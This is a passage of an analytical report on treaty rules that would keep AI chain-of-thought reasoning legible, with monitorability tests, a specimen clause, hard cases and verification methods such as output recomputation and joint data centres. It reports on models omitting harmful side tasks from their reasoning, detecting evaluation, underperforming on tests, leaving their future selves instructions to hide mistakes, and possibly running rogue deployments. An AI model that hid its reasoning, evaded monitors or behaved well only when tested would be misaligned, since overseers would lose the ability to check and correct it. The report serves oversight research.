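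A small gain may mean that the CoT has become uninformative, or that monitors have become better at judging actions, which would be good news. A treaty that set a minimum gain could therefore punish a developer for making its model's actions easier to check. A safer treaty would set a maximum for missed harm and treat a falling gain as a reason to ask questions.

An example with invented numbers shows why readability alone is not enough. Testers give a model 100 tasks that include a hidden harmful side task and 100 that don't. They allow a monitor five false alarms on the 100 tasks without one.

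| Measure | Invented pass mark | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Average readability | At least 3.5 | 3.8 (160 CoTs score 4, and 40 score 3) |
| Harm caught from actions alone | None | 55 of 100 |
| Harm caught from actions and CoT | At least 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Gain from reading the CoT | Reported only | 3 percentage points |

The model easily passes the readability test because it describes the legitimate part of each task in clear English. But it leaves out the side task, so the CoT gives the monitor almost no useful information, and the monitor misses 42 of the 100 harmful runs. The gain of three runs could be due to chance.

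### The 21 candidates and the audit

Davies and Bearman chose their indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether a method exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily developers could collect it and how willing developers would be to report it. Outside access to raw CoTs scored highest, with 22 out of 25. Details of the architecture scored 17, partly because they are commercially sensitive, but Davies and Bearman included them because a model can write a CoT that it doesn't need.

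They left training pressure on the CoT out of their indicators, although they call it the best-documented cause of obscured reasoning. They scored it 5 for information, but only 1 for outside verification and 12 in total. A standard built from their indicators would detect obscured reasoning but not the training that caused it.

The scores are rough. One author assigned them, a co-author reviewed them, and about ten outside researchers commented on the leading candidates. Only the meanings of 1 and 5 were defined.

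The audit covered what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. All three fully disclosed the gain from reading the chain of thought but only partly disclosed the other four indicators. "Partly" could mean that a company tested only one kind of task, reported the result in a research paper instead of the model's safety document, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind's readability figures matched the recommended measure, but the company did not report faithfulness systematically. Anthropic scored unfaithful reasoning in an automated audit. The companies' methods differed too much for direct comparison.

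Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set of five indicators is feasible, since at least one company has reported each. Their audit supports a weaker conclusion, because no company had fully disclosed more than one of the five. They recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who have deeper access.

### The measures as treaty terms

The table's two score columns come from Davies and Bearman. The last two columns are extrapolations, because no known source assesses these measures for a treaty.

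| Measure | Total (of 25) | Outside verification (of 5) | How a developer could game it | Dependence on testers' effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 18 | 4 | Train for fluent but empty text | Low |
| Cue tests | 19 | 4 | Train the model to mention familiar kinds of hint | Moderate, since weak hints show nothing |
| Perturbation and necessity tests | 19 | 4 | Train on the alterations testers use | Moderate |
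| Paraphrase tests | 20 | 4 | Train on the testers' style of rewording | Moderate |
| Missed harm | 19 | 3 | Choose easy cases, or tune the monitor to the test | High |
| Gain from the CoT | 16 | 2 | Compare with a weak monitor of actions | High |
| No-CoT time horizon | Not scored | Not scored | Have the model underperform | High |

Missed harm and the gain from the CoT are the measures closest to a treaty's purpose, but they are the hardest for outsiders to verify. Readability is easier to verify but reveals less. Outsiders need raw CoTs to reproduce any of these results except the no-CoT horizon. Outside researchers measured Astra's no-CoT horizon without raw CoTs, though they presumably relied on OpenAI's count of hidden reasoning tokens to know that Astra had written none.

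Davies and Bearman deliberately do not prescribe particular tests. The experts they consulted advised against it, and companies can game a test more easily if it is fixed in advance. A treaty would have to specify the tests, because otherwise each government would pick ones its own developers pass. The choice of questions alone can change the result. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, 2025) found that the hardest question set gave the lowest average monitorability scores.

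The parties could agree on the type of task, the monitor and the false-alarm rate, and let inspectors draw new questions for each test. OpenAI released most of its suite in April 2026 but held back tests that used private or restricted data. The critics discovered that an "impossible" task was solvable when they rebuilt one of the released tests, which is a good reason to publish methods and retired questions. Current questions should stay secret so that nobody can train on them.

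Chance also affects results. If a model's true rate of missed harm is 20 per cent, a test of 100 harmful runs will usually give a figure between 12 and 28 per cent. With 2,500 runs, the range narrows to about 18 to 22 per cent. SALT II's five per cent rule left the two sides arguing over a true value that neither could establish. An AI clause could avoid such a dispute by fixing the number of runs and treating the measured rate as final.

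It is more difficult to write into a treaty how hard testers should try to bring out evasion. Emmons and colleagues measure only how a model behaves when nobody encourages it to hide anything. OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on the "impossible" coding tasks, and its monitor then caught less of the cheating. Asking Astra to be more monitorable brought no improvement. Passing such a test shows only that these testers did not bring out evasion with these methods.

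The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the maximum. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as strong evidence about the model. A government would also have much less reason than a rival to push hard when testing its own country's developer. The treaty should therefore specify the testers' time, computing power and access.

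### Combining tests with a design limit

A test-based standard can catch losses of legibility that a depth limit would miss. Astra's greater control over its CoT is one example, if OpenAI is right that architecture did not cause it, though tests could have detected the change only after OpenAI had trained the model.

A depth limit does not depend on how the model behaves. It would rule out a design that allows long hidden reasoning even if testers had not yet learned how to elicit that reasoning, or if the model was deliberately underperforming.

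The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) both publishing monitorability tests and, "all else equal", preferring architectures that need a CoT for long reasoning. Davies and Bearman's first condition likewise pairs access to the CoT with details of the design.

Using both kinds of rule would also let inspectors check one result against the other, although the sources do not make this argument. Suppose a treaty limits models to three times the depth of a reference model and a no-CoT horizon of 15 minutes. One developer declares a model at 2.8 times the reference depth, and testers measure a horizon of three minutes, no better than that of much shallower models. The model complies with both rules, but developers seldom add depth that achieves nothing, so the model may be hiding its ability, or the test may not suit it.

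Another developer declares a model at the reference depth, and testers measure 14 minutes, compared with four for similar models. This model also passes both rules. The result might come from better training or from loops the developer did not declare. Some of Astra's critics reasoned this way when they argued that its general ability could not explain its no-CoT results.

A mismatch would not prove a breach, so the clause should first require an explanation and, if that fails, a closer inspection. Even then, a shallow model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could satisfy both rules without arousing suspicion.

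## Testing a draft clause on hard cases

Drafters who want to limit a model's design or require it to pass tests need wording that still works for systems nobody had in mind when the parties signed. The clause below is an invented example for trying this out, and its numbers are placeholders.

> 1. No party, and no developer in its territory, shall deliberately make the reasoning of an AI model less legible.
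> 2. No party or developer shall train or run a model whose NLS depth exceeds three times that of the reference model. Before training begins, the developer shall produce a circuit showing that the model will stay within this limit.
> 3. Each developer shall keep its models' raw chains of thought for 180 days and show them to inspectors on request.
> 4. This article does not restrict:
>    - measures that keep a chain of thought from customers, competitors or thieves, but not from inspectors;
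>    - specialised models, such as image generators, that cannot do general tasks;
>    - research models less capable than the best public models of six months earlier;
>    - calculations that the parties' expert body has found incapable of carrying a model's reasoning.

The exceptions for specialised and less capable models follow the scope that Redwood Research proposed for company reports. The clause still covers prototypes near the frontier, partly because an unmonitorable design is easier to abandon early in its development. The last exception is meant for cases like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose balancing calculation adds depth but can't carry dangerous reasoning.

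### The nearest published texts

The nearest treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would stop the development of superintelligence altogether. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

The draft's *Article VIII* is meant to prevent research that advances frontier AI or undermines the parties' ability to carry out the treaty's measures. It restricts five kinds of work: better methods for making frontier models, training that is decentralised or suited to consumer hardware, forms of AI other than machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. An international agency would class each activity as either Banned or Controlled. Governments would have to monitor Controlled activities and open them to review.

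The draft counts architectures among the methods for making frontier models, so *Article VIII* would cover latent reasoning that made models more capable or efficient, just as it would cover an improved ordinary transformer. Legibility isn't part of this test, and a change that made reasoning unreadable without improving anything would probably fit none of the five categories. The definition also leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. A developer that linked trained models through their internal numbers might therefore not be covered.

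Article X of the draft repeats the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment that impedes verification by national technical means. Because the draft lists cyber and signals tools among those means, a party could argue that the ban covers encrypting chains of thought on a company's server. The specimen's first exception would prevent that argument, as long as inspectors can read the text.

*What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. A company can apply such a rule to itself and settle doubtful cases as they arise, but rival states would first need to agree on what counts as neuralese.

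### Rulings on six cases

| Case | Ruling under the specimen | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Looped or recurrent model | Allowed up to three times the reference depth | Settled by calculation, with a few designs left to experts |
| DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model | Banned | Probably wrong, and a matter for experts |
| CoT garbled by ordinary reinforcement learning | Allowed | Wrong |
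| Users see only summaries | Allowed if the developer keeps the raw CoT for inspectors | Settled |
| Readable model trained on an opaque model's outputs | Allowed | Wrong unless the developer discloses it and experts test the model |
| Agents that exchange internal states | Banned if the exchange adds enough depth, otherwise disputable | Partly wrong |

### A looped or recurrent model

Under the specimen clause, a looped model whose single pass is as deep as the reference model could loop at most three times. The clause treats it like an ordinary model with three times as many layers, which is reasonable because both can do about the same amount of consecutive hidden work.

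Sheffield and colleagues describe a variant that shares stored numbers between layers at different depths. Its depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so even a moderately long text would take it past the ceiling.

Recurrent models can fare differently under the clause. Mamba's output can be computed in parallel, though the model usually passes a hidden state from each token to the next, which adds depth across the whole text. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, so the developer could submit the parallel circuit, which is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer's. The depth of COCONUT, an experimental Meta design with a latent chain of thought, can't be reduced this way, and it would exceed the ceiling after a few latent steps.

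Models that adjust their own weights while working on a task are harder to classify. An adjustment could carry hidden reasoning from one step to the next, so Sheffield and colleagues count it towards depth, unlike ordinary updates between tasks. They see room for debate about the simplest kind of mid-task adjustment, which only trains the model to predict the text in front of it. They are more worried when developers have also trained the model to make adjustments that will be useful later, since it could learn to store its thinking in its weights. An expert body would have to examine the training method.

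### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from its Gemma 4 26B model, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token after another. Each step passes the next one the current draft, which people can read, and a set of numbers for each position that blends the remaining candidate words.

Suppose the parties choose that Gemma 4 model as their reference. The blends are unreadable under the NLS criteria, so the hidden computation runs through all 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives an upper bound of 608,016 on DiffusionGemma's depth, compared with 21,235 for Gemma 4. That is 28.6 times the reference, so the draft clause bans DiffusionGemma.

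If the parties instead count the blends as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the reference, and the model passes easily. Compliance depends entirely on how the parties classify the blends, because the model and its behaviour are the same in both calculations.

Stopping earlier would not help DiffusionGemma much. It usually needs only 12 to 16 steps, but each step after the first adds 12,435 to the bound, so in normal use it would still be about 7.6 to 9.9 times as deep as the reference. It would have to stop after four steps to comply.

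To test how much the blends might hide, the researchers kept only the words with a probability above 3 per cent. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks. In a separate test on 800 user prompts, more than 85 per cent of the words above that threshold, even in the first steps, matched or resembled a word at or near the same position in the finished text. Monitors did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter.

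Other results were less reassuring. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence, writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and then replaced it, so the finished text lacked a step the answer depended on. The monitoring tests also ran over many blocks, which the model writes in order much as an ordinary model writes tokens, so they could have missed a loss of monitorability within a single block.

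Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpretability methods can fully replace a chain of thought and expect them to work worse on larger models. The DeepMind researchers also warn that their results may not hold for models with different training or larger blocks.

On this evidence, the specimen clause's ban on DiffusionGemma is probably a mistake. Declaring all such blends readable would be a worse one, because it would also allow later models whose blends nobody could interpret. An expert body could instead approve a particular model after tests like these, and retest it if the developer changed its training.

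A developer could also avoid the problem by passing on only the draft. Sheffield and colleagues count such diffusion models as shallow, although they suspect the models' reasoning would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. Depth can miss this difficulty because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, a readable snapshot shows part of a computation's state but not necessarily how the model got there. The duty to keep the raw CoT should therefore cover any diffusion model's intermediate drafts as well as its final text.

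### A chain of thought garbled by ordinary training

Suppose a developer rewards a model only for correct answers, and its chain of thought gradually turns into fragments that nobody can follow. The model stays under the ceiling because its NLS depth has not changed, and the general ban does not apply because the developer did not intend the loss. The draft clause therefore allows the model even though inspectors can no longer read its reasoning.

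This gap is large. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists four threats to readable reasoning. Two of them, drift away from legible English and the indirect effects of other training, are usually unintended.

A clause requiring every CoT to stay legible would invite the cosmetic training that Sheffield and colleagues wanted to avoid when they left legibility out of NLS depth. They accept, though, that a little direct pressure might preserve readability without much harm.

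A narrower addition would define "deliberately": *A developer acts deliberately if it continues to train or run a model, without repairing it, after agreed tests show that the model's reasoning has become illegible.* Inspectors could then look at test results and dates instead of arguing about motives.

The developer might still choose a superficial repair. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant predicted that companies facing an expensive retraining would instead do a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability. A repaired model should therefore have to pass tests of whether its reasoning is faithful and whether monitors miss harm, as well as tests of readability.

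An inspector might find it hard to tell this model from one whose developer had given it an invented vocabulary, since both write text that people can't read, but the training records would show which it was. The draft clause treats the two differently because invented tokens don't count as readable steps. The second model's depth therefore grows with every invented token it writes and soon exceeds the ceiling.

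### A developer that shows users only summaries

The specimen clause allows a developer to show customers only summaries of the chain of thought if it keeps the raw version and inspectors can read it. The clause is meant for verification, which does not require customers to see the reasoning. A developer that kept only the summaries would breach it, because inspectors could not check what the summaries had left out.

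Agents on long tasks are a hard case because they periodically replace their earlier text with a summary and continue from that. These summaries are part of the model's reasoning. Scribner reports that OpenAI found some models leaving instructions for their future selves to cover up mistakes. The developer should have to keep both the summary and the text it replaced.

### A readable model trained on an opaque model's outputs

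A developer could build a model that reasons in internal numbers, collect the text it produces and train an ordinary transformer on that text. The draft clause allows the second model because it writes a normal chain of thought and has a normal depth.

In most cases the developer would already have exceeded the ceiling by building the first model. But that model might come from a country outside the treaty or fall under the exception for less capable research models, and the ordinary transformer could still inherit dangerous skills from it.

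It can be hard to decide even whether the opaque model's text counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues consider a model that learned to imitate human writing while its developer was also training its hidden connections. They would still count its text as readable, because the simultaneous training on human writing kept the words close to their ordinary meanings. If the developer trained the hidden connections afterwards, the text might no longer qualify. They think nobody needs to settle this in advance if companies disclose when they train on the outputs of deep models.

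The draft clause should require that disclosure and let the expert body order extra tests, such as paraphrase tests. Banning every such model would go too far, because text from opaque models could easily end up in ordinary training data without a developer's knowledge.

### Agents that exchange internal states

Agents can pass each other internal numbers instead of text. According to Scribner, a July 2026 study found that experimental agents working this way finished tasks four times faster than agents using text, and were up to 14.6 per cent more accurate. Companies would therefore have good commercial reasons to try this method.

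If each agent's numbers feed into another agent's full pass, the depth of the whole chain counts and soon exceeds the ceiling. But the sharing of stored numbers that worries Redwood Research might add too little depth to reach the ceiling. Only the general ban would then apply, and a developer could argue that it protects the reasoning of "an AI model" but not messages between models. To prevent this, the specimen clause should cover both reasoning and communication, as Microsoft's wording does.

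A cap on the total computation that a group of agents does without readable text would soon be out of date, but an outright ban would last longer. Sheffield and colleagues note that this total rises in direct proportion to each model's computation, so it is growing much faster than depth.

The draft clause would need an exception for routine caching, where a system reuses stored numbers to avoid processing the same text twice. A workable test is whether the receiving model would have computed the same numbers itself from text that inspectors can see.

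Agents can also leave unreadable memories for later sessions. The specimen clause counts these memories towards depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention a possible exemption for very slow loops, such as one step a day or a week, because rapid loops are more worrying. A treaty should probably not adopt this exemption, since a model could pursue a harmful plan over several months.

### The expert body's powers

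Several of these rulings depend on a body that can interpret technical terms and change them as designs develop. The draft superintelligence treaty in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives its research division both powers. It also lets the agency's head change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a 15-member council approves it. The council decides by majority vote if its members can't reach consensus within 24 hours.

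Two rival states could copy the 30-day limit, but with one vote each, neither could outvote the other. If their experts disagreed about a new design, the outcome would depend on the rule that applied in the meantime. The safer rule is to treat a new kind of intermediate step as unreadable until both states approve it. The developer would then have a reason to produce evidence, as Google DeepMind did for DiffusionGemma. But either state could block a harmless design to hold back a competitor, so the two should agree beforehand which test results would require them to approve a design.

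## Checking compliance inside a rival's data centres

An expert body that rules on designs and test results has to work from what developers submit, so someone must check that the submissions are true and complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate those two tasks for any rule on large-scale AI. For a clause on legible reasoning, they leave an inspector with three things to establish:

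- The declared design is the one that runs.
- The CoT the developer shows is the one the model produced.
- The developer uses no undeclared model.

A government that meant to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to detect. If they had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false design or a doctored chain of thought but only a 20 per cent chance of finding an undeclared model, the government would use an undeclared model. Baker and colleagues therefore judge an inspection system by its weakest part.

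No known source applies these methods to a clause on chains of thought, so their use here is an extrapolation. The readiness column below draws mostly on Baker and colleagues and on Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026). Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, so the ratings assume a fairly cooperative developer.

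| Method | What it could help to establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews and whistleblower channels | All three | Usable now, reliability unknown |
| Embedded evaluators who read raw CoTs | All three, within one company | In use at Anthropic |
| Recomputing logged outputs | Design and CoT | Tested on small open models |
| Security features in AI chips | Design and CoT | On sale, but two to three years from routine use in AI services |
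| Cryptographic proof of each output | Design and CoT | Five to ten years away |
| Network taps and power meters | No undeclared model in known data centres | Partly designed |
| Tracking AI chips | No hidden data centres | Inspections could start now |
| Jointly verified data centre | A safe place to run other checks | Proposed |

### Checking the declared design

Redwood Research proposed in September 2026 that companies report the opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models and that outside evaluators verify the figures without seeing the designs. Each company would publish its counting method and apply it privately to its own models. The evaluators would interview employees who know the design, and any employee who saw a false figure could report it to them. The published result would include the greatest depth among models in real use and the depth of the models staff use most.

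The proposal also includes a cross-check that can be done without knowing the design. If a new method improves a model's ability without a CoT much more than expected from past experience, given the rise in its overall ability, the method may be enabling hidden reasoning. Redwood Research would also like companies to reveal roughly what share of their research computing power and staff they devote to designs of this kind.

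Interviews and whistleblowing work better when more people know the secret. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. If each person who knows of a false declaration has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one person in a group of 100 does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. In a group of ten, it is 18 per cent. A state could keep the group small and watch its members closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

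An engineer in a rival state would also take a much greater risk by talking to foreign inspectors than an American would by talking to an American non-profit. Baker and colleagues suggest giving all relevant staff regular private meetings with inspectors, so that nobody stands out by asking for one, and limiting the questions to an agreed list. This might deter a company from lying, but it seems less likely to protect someone whose own government had ordered the lie.

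A technical check would rely less on anyone's courage. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. It could check a model's depth as follows:

1. When the developer finishes a model, it publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the exact code and weights without revealing them.
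2. It sends an encrypted copy of the code and weights to the joint centre.
3. The centre's computers confirm that the copy matches the string.
4. They run an agreed depth calculator on the code and release one result, whether the model is under the ceiling.

The two sides would share control of the building. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust their results. To be confident that no other information gets out, the inspected side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. Nobody has shown that such a centre would withstand two determined intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

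The depth result applies only to the copy in the joint centre, so inspectors still have to link that copy to the model running in the developer's own data centres. Security features in AI chips offer one way to do this. A chip with secure boot starts only approved system software, and that software can sign a record of which code and weights produced an output. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see. The British AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private computing.

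Current chips are probably not secure enough for a treaty. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. An American inspector would also have to trust chips designed by Huawei, and a Chinese inspector would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues think separate monitoring devices, attached to the chips or the network, could be ready after several months of concentrated work, whereas new chip features would take years.

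### Checking that a CoT is genuine

Outside evaluators already read raw CoTs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw CoTs, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. One conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning they would run on their own without people knowing.

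Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. They can compare a chain of thought with the records around it and ask engineers in the office about anything odd, which makes a forgery harder to sustain.

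These companies volunteered, and each can withdraw its consent. A rival government would want evidence that does not depend on the host's goodwill, and recomputing the model's output could provide some.

A model chooses each token partly by chance, so an inspector who simply reran it would usually get different text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this uncertainty by having both sides use the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The computer adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

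zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Because the seed determines the noise, the inspector can work out which token the model should have picked at every position. Suppose T is 1 and the model scores "launch" at 5.0 and "wait" at 4.6. The seed gives noise of 0.2 and 0.9, so the totals are 5.2 and 5.5 and the model should pick "wait". If the log shows "wait", the gap is zero. If it shows "launch", the gap is 0.3, which a rounding difference between two computers might explain if such gaps are common in honest runs. A token with a total of 1.0 would leave a gap of 4.5, and the declared model almost certainly didn't write a log with many gaps of that size.

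The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens. In the experiments, which used three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a full-precision model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight. The developer does not need to change how it runs the model, and checking a finished text is usually faster than generating it because the computer can process all the tokens at once.

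The method worked less well when the two sides used different equipment. For the largest model, differences between two generations of Nvidia chip hid the smallest change the researchers tested, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, unless they scored the gaps differently. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tackles the same problem by comparing each run with an ideal calculation free of rounding errors. Rounding produces a predictable spread of small differences from that ideal, while a substituted model produces larger ones.

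A treaty would have to fix the random seeds beforehand, or a developer could generate a hundred chains of thought for the same task and log the most innocent-looking one. Baker and colleagues suggest making outputs depend on a value that the inspector supplies, which would also show that the developer had not prepared the outputs in advance.

Recomputation could also help with the design question. If a developer declared two loops and ran twenty, the scores would differ and the tokens should stop matching. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this, but they detected much subtler changes.

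Another kind of check compares compressed records of the model's internal numbers. It detected the four-bit copy from only two tokens, but it shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A developer could write any CoT it liked, feed it through the declared model and record the resulting numbers, which would pass perfectly.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would be better than either method if they were practical. Karvonen and colleagues report an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also rules out such proofs for everyday use.

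None of these methods would catch a developer that used a secret model for the real work and had the declared model do a harmless version of the same task for the log. The log would be genuine, and recomputation would confirm it. To catch this, inspectors need an independent record of what entered and left the computers.

### How many records to check

Inspectors could recompute only a small sample of a developer's CoTs. The developer would first publish a commitment to the full log. The inspectors would then pick records at random, so the developer could not know which ones to leave alone. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

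1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of records falsified | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, the inspectors need to sample about 3/p records, where p is the share of records that contain a violation. For a given p, the size of the log hardly matters, so 3,000 checks work almost as well on a billion records as on a million.

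Inspectors are likely to catch a developer that falsifies records routinely, for example because its model reasons in internal numbers and the company invents CoTs to cover this up. They are much less likely to catch rare fraud. If one CoT in a million shows a model planning an attack and the developer replaces only that one, a sample of 30,000 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors could improve their odds by sampling more heavily from the most dangerous kinds of work, such as hacking and weapons research.

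The table also assumes that recomputation never makes a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest records, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms, as many as the number of forgeries expected in the sample if 1 per cent of records were false. Inspectors should therefore repeat the check on the same type of hardware the developer used before making an accusation.

### Looking for undeclared models

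In a known data centre, inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Baker and colleagues estimate the chip-hours the work should have taken by dividing its number of operations by the most that one chip could plausibly do in an hour. Inspectors then compare this estimate with the time the chips were active, which they could measure with electricity meters.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared work accounts for 6.5 million. The remaining 700,000 would keep about 970 chips busy all month. The developer may have run its software inefficiently. Baker and colleagues note that chips can reach anywhere from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the work. But the developer may also have run another model. The method was designed to find training runs that use thousands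 of chips for several months, and Baker and colleagues accept that smaller uses could fall within its margin of error. These could easily include a latent-reasoning model that a state used on only a few important problems.

Network taps would give a closer view by recording a random sample of the data that passes between machines. A tap on one server might have to handle 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. No one yet knows how to tell from such samples whether the machines ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. Such a device might also expose a developer that runs a declared model for show, because the real task would have left traces in the traffic.

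Finding hidden data centres is a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Developers can increasingly spread a training run over many small sites, but only a few factories make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory, then check random samples of the recorded chips until their owners destroy them.

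MIRI's *Summary* of its report says inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. A chip could also report its rough location by exchanging signals with several distant servers, since the delay shows how far the chip is from each one. A state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake those reports. The millions of chips already sold are also a problem, because their owners would have to account for them after the fact.

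### The conflict between transparency and security

Each of these checks could show a rival something it was not meant to learn. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks essay on AI verification, starts from work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. States will not sign a treaty unless they can see enough to judge whether the other side is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses they could exploit in a war. Sometimes any access sufficient to verify compliance would expose too much, so the states sign no treaty even if both would prefer mutual restraint.

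The conflict is worst when permitted and forbidden work look alike and happen in the same building. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A data centre is as visible from outside as a silo, but the work inside is as hard to classify as a fermenter's, because the same chips may serve customers, researchers and spies.

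CoTs make the problem worse, because an inspector must read the text that the developer most wants to protect. A rival could train its own model to imitate the reasoning, which is one reason OpenAI has given for hiding it from customers. A CoT from a coding task might contain the developer's unpublished methods, and one from an intelligence agency might name a target.

The pressure for secrecy is strong even between parties that trust each other. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators sensitive material about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. That may satisfy a public that trusts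 METR, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept a conclusion whose evidence it could not see, and a rival is the kind of reader Anthropic wanted to keep that evidence from.

The jointly verified data centre is the best available answer. Developers could send sampled chains of thought there, and an agreed AI grader could score them and release only a pass or a fail for each. A thousand such results would total 125 bytes, far too little to copy a model. The developer would still worry about what the grader was really testing for, and the inspectors would worry about whether the developer had trained its model to pass that grader's tests. Harack and colleagues also ask whether states would accept purely automatic checks or want people to look at doubtful cases. Human reviewers would remember what they read, so more than a pass or a fail could leave the data centre.

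### Better monitoring and the room for agreement

Daley argues that better monitoring technology could make a treaty harder to achieve. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs, under which a monitor receives only simple confirmations that each run stayed within the rules. A series of these would reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, they might reveal when its next model was due. AI makes such inferences easier, and a state must also consider what a rival could learn from the stored data using AI systems ten years from now.

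A state that fears spying will hand over less data. The other side is then less certain about compliance and asks for more access, while domestic opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty to demand stricter inspection. Stricter inspection increases the fear of spying. Daley writes, "A technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

Daley's remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. An inspection channel should separate the answer about compliance from everything else by technical means, not just by an inspector's promise to look away. The inspected state should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. Before a channel was used, experts from both sides would test how much it leaked when someone queried it repeatedly or combined its results with other data. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six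 narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that anyone could do so for a whole agreement against a hostile state. A filter also cannot limit what a rival learns from its own spies.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it, but they still expect rules on data centres to become verifiable within about five years of serious effort. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the hopeful one depends on a joint data centre and monitoring devices that nobody has yet built at scale. Daley's argument for a feedback loop comes from the history of nuclear talks, and no AI negotiation has tested it either.

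The checks for a CoT clause could be introduced in order of how easily their results can be filtered. A depth limit is easy to filter, because a calculator can reduce an entire design to a yes or no. A test of whether a CoT is genuine is also fairly easy, since the joint centre can recompute the text without showing it to anyone. Judging whether the text is legible and honest is hardest, because a doubtful case may need a human reader. States that trust each other little could begin with the depth limit and add the reading of CoTs once the joint centre had proved reliable.

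### Secret military and internal models

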